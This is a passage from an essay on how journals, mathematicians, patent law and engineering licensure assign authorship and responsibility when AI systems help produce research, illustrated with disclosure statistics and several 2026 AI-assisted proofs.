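The policy regulates how an author works, which is easier to write a rule about than what an author understands, but it can give the wrong result in particular cases. A philosopher who took an argument from a model and then spent a year examining it may understand it better than a colleague who wrote a careless argument alone. The policy is also hard to enforce. Referees and editors are not allowed to give a manuscript to any AI system, including the AI-text detector Pangram, so the journal depends heavily on authors' declarations. An honest declaration makes rejection more likely, which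 gives authors a reason to disclose less. The journal's main deterrent is that it may retract papers whose authors hid their use of AI.

Mathematicians have written the most detailed statement of principle. A conference in Leiden in September 2025 led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues, which individual mathematicians can sign. Three of its recommendations bear directly on signing a result:

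- Human authors have sole responsibility for the correctness of arguments and results, and for complete and accurate citations, when they use automated techniques.
- Credit and responsibility belong to humans, and mathematicians shouldn't give either to automated systems.
- Because AI tools are bad at attributing ideas, authors must make an active effort to find and credit the sources behind a new result. If they can't do so satisfactorily, the paper should say so.

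The declaration lists understanding among the values of mathematics, since a proof should convey why its conclusion is true. But its clause on responsibility is about correctness, and a mathematician can be confident that a theorem is correct because a proof checker accepted it. The declaration comes closest to requiring understanding in its recommendations for mathematical organisations. These organisations might require "human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools", alongside formal verification or outside review before submission. This is one of several options, and each organisation would decide whether to adopt it.

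Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, offers a reason why older rules never mentioned understanding. Only a person who understood a deep theorem could have produced it, so publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify its contributors and show that they understood it.

The publication of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations did not show that anyone understood the result, as it once would have. According to Gamburd, some ten thousand software agents produced the 166-page text in 88 hours, and 616,000 lines of Lean certified it. When he wrote, shortly after its release in September 2026, nobody had publicly said that they had read it in full. He contrasts it with related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also had help from machines. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.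 Requiring a description written by a human would distinguish the two cases, at least if colleagues could question the writer.

### How often authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared these rules with what authors do. In January 2025, about 70% of the 5,114 leading journals they examined had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of those, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

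He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they estimate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, which implies signs of AI in roughly 17% of papers.

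The policies had no detectable effect on how much people used AI. The estimated share of AI-written text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. About 70% of journals had a policy, and two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals. This is close to what one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure either, but the comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

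These figures don't measure how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu's method estimates the amount of AI text in large groups of papers and doesn't distinguish light polishing from wholesale generation. Some journals also adopted their policies too late to affect the papers in the sample. But these problems don't easily explain so wide a gap, and there are signs of it elsewhere. Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, report that researchers have detected AI-generated text in nearly 90% of orthopaedic papers, while public disclosure remains extremely low.

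He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know the rules or are unsure what they cover, and that others fear editors and reviewers will think less of them. Mirończuk cites an experiment that gives some support to this fear. In it, 402 American laypeople trusted a researcher less for delegating part of a study to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. The participants didn't learn whether anyone had checked the model's work, so a statement that describes the checks might reduce trust less. Experienced editors might also react differently from laypeople.

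The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* has tried to remove the fear of disclosing AI use. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) say that every paper the journal publishes must now carry an AI disclosure statement, and that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. Because every paper has a statement, including one no longer singles anyone out. This seems more likely to produce honest answers than BJPS's approach, but it gives up trying to discourage uses that the editors think are bad for the discipline.

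### Kretschmer's case for detailed disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, the computer scientist William Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. He bases the proposal partly on his experience choosing papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers in his pile, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were obvious at once. The others took more work to identify, and one received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

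Kretschmer suspects that papers like these account for the increase, and the numbers are consistent with this. If submissions rise by half, the increase makes up a third of the new total, and 12 of the 42 papers in one reviewer's pile (29%) were of this kind. That is a small sample, though, and nobody counted such papers in earlier years.

The people listed as authors on one paper admitted that they had never read it. A language model had written all of it, and they wanted to see whether it would get past human referees. They planned to use the referees' comments to train their system. They don't meet even the weakest definition of authorship, since people who haven't read a paper can't answer for anything in it.

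SODA already had a disclosure rule, which Kretschmer calls so vague as to be effectively useless. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few who complied gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He argues that scientific writing should be forthright, and that an author in doubt should include more detail than strictly necessary. He also thinks mathematicians are badly prepared for the problem. Because proofs protected their results from the replication failures seen in psychology and medicine, they never had to make research ethics central to their training.

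His own essay includes the kind of statement he has in mind. He writes that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, find words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Readers therefore know which parts to check for a model's typical mistakes.

Mirończuk describes a less demanding proposal by Resnik and Hosseini, which would make disclosure compulsory only when authors use AI intentionally and substantially, so that it affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. Authors would not have to report trivial uses, but they would have to decide which uses are substantial. SODA's experience suggests that some would classify substantial uses as trivial.

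Detailed disclosure also has practical limits. BJPS asks authors who used AI in complex ways to list the tools, the dates and the exact wording of their prompts, so that readers can reconstruct the steps. This is feasible for one philosopher using a chatbot, but a full record of ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would be far too long for a referee to read.

Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure would solve everything. People who submit papers they haven't read may also lie about how they wrote them. A detailed disclosure rule could still help, because a false answer to a specific question is easier to punish than silence in response to a vague one. An honest author's statement can show readers where a model was involved, but it can't establish authorial warrant, because an author can accurately report that a model wrote a proof without understanding how the proof works.

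### Inventors

Under American patent law, an inventor must be a human being, as the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), and must have conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make it without extensive research.

In *Diamond Rubber Co. v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Co.* (1911), a dispute over a rubber tyre patent, the US Supreme Court held that an inventor need not understand the scientific principles behind the invention. The court considered it immaterial whether he could "stand a successful examination" on them. Mirończuk's recommendation of live questioning would make such an examination the test of authorship.

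A person can be an inventor in law before knowing whether the invention works. *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994) concerned six patents on the use of the drug AZT against HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea, and government scientists then showed that AZT was active against the virus in human cells. For five of the patents, the Federal Circuit held that the Burroughs Wellcome scientists had conceived the invention before they learned the results.

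Patent law protects the public by requiring a patent to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Others can therefore test whether it works, even if nobody can explain how.

In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office applied these principles to AI in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. It withdrew its February 2024 guidance, which had assessed a person's contribution with a test designed for joint inventors. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment and software, and applies the ordinary test of conception to the human, under which a general goal or a research plan isn't enough to qualify.

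Suppose a chemist uses a model to find a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the output is one she had never considered. She had only a goal before she read the output, and her definite idea of the molecule came from the model. If a colleague had suggested it, the colleague would be the inventor. Under the guidance, however, the model is an instrument, so there is no other inventor, and it is unclear whether reading the output counts as conceiving the molecule. Her claim to inventorship would be stronger if she had substantially modified the molecule herself.

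A researcher can patent a molecule without knowing why the model proposed it or how it blocks its target enzyme, provided that she conceived it. In the terms Duede used for the knot theorem, inventorship depends on the context of discovery, not the context of justification.

### Engineers in responsible charge

American states license professional engineers, who certify drawings with a seal. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that weren't prepared under their direction and control. Such direction and control is usually called *responsible charge*. Under NSPE's position statement, an engineer who reviews finished drawings without having been involved in the design isn't in responsible charge.

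Florida's rules require an engineer in responsible charge to be able to answer questions about engineering decisions, such as the design criteria, method of analysis or choice of materials. The answers must be detailed enough to leave little doubt of the engineer's proficiency. This requirement is close to authorial warrant, and much more demanding than ICMJE's promise that somebody will investigate.

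An engineer can pass the test without knowing how every tool works internally. If a network gives a beam depth of 40 centimetres, she has to explain why that depth is enough for the loads, but not why the network produced that figure. She can do this by analysing the beam with established methods. She would struggle to pass by saying that the network had been right in thousands of earlier tests, because that answer contains no engineering decision about this beam.

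NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A licensed environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant at a site and to design changes to the groundwater equipment there. The mentor who used to review the engineer's work had retired. The engineer drafted the report with a language model, then checked it thoroughly against professional literature. For the designs, the engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool and gave the results only a cursory review before sealing them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features, including some that local regulations required.

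The board didn't object to the use of AI itself. It found that the engineer was competent to write the report and that the checking was adequate, but criticised the engineer for entering the client's confidential information into the software without permission. It also found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the designs without maintaining responsible charge. It concluded that the engineer had no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it.

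The board therefore took nearly the opposite position from the journals, which insist on disclosure but say little about how well an author must understand the work. It cared about the engineer's competence and checking, and treated the AI like other design software. One likely reason is that a journal's readers can examine a paper and disagree with it, so information about its origin is useful to them, whereas people who use a water system or a bridge can't check the drawings and have to rely on the engineer.

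It is less clear whether a thorough review would have been enough for the designs. The board criticized the review for being cursory, which suggests that a thorough one might have been enough. NSPE's position statement suggests otherwise, because someone who checks a machine's finished drawings, however carefully, may have had no part in designing them. An engineer can avoid this problem by setting the design criteria beforehand, comparing alternatives and making the main choices, and letting the tool fill in the details.

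### Three results from late 2026

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest set of cables connecting a group of towns. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers described their work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying what OpenAI's model had produced.

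Different rules would treat these three authors very differently:

| Rule | How the authors would fare |
|---|---|
| ICMJE | Probably qualify, if verifying and simplifying a proof is a substantial contribution |
| PLOS, wording of May 2026 | Fail if "own ideas" means ideas they thought of themselves |
| BJPS | Risk rejection without review |
| Leiden Declaration | Comply, if they take responsibility for correctness and credit earlier work |
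| US patent law | Doubtful as inventors, even if the algorithm were patentable |
| Engineers' responsible charge | Could probably answer questions about the result, but may not have directed the work |

The authors were as open about their use of AI as any disclosure rule could require, but their openness would count against them under half of these rules. They can probably also defend the proof, since people who simplify an argument usually understand it. The Leiden Declaration assigns credit and responsibility together to humans, but these authors accepted responsibility and gave away most of the credit. A rule that separated the two would describe their paper more accurately.

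On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

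Claude's signature would break the rules of ICMJE, PLOS and BJPS, and it goes against the Leiden Declaration. But journals can enforce their rules only on papers submitted to them, and Anthropic published this paper itself. By contrast, a Stanford conference that He and Bu mention requires authors to list an AI system first.

The signature honestly records where the argument came from, and the formal proof leaves little doubt that the result is true. But the signature doesn't commit any particular person to answer questions about the paper or correct its account of earlier work. Anthropic could have fixed this by naming a researcher as responsible for the paper and crediting Claude in the text with the argument.

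The third case concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

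A proof checker can't catch this fault, because missing citations don't affect whether a proof is valid. A disclosure statement wouldn't have revealed it either, since everyone already knew that AI had produced the proof. ICMJE and the Leiden Declaration both make humans responsible for citing sources that a model used without attribution. This duty may require more understanding than the duty to be correct. An author can run a program to confirm that a theorem is true, but somebody has to follow the argument and know the earlier work to recognise whose ideas a proof uses.
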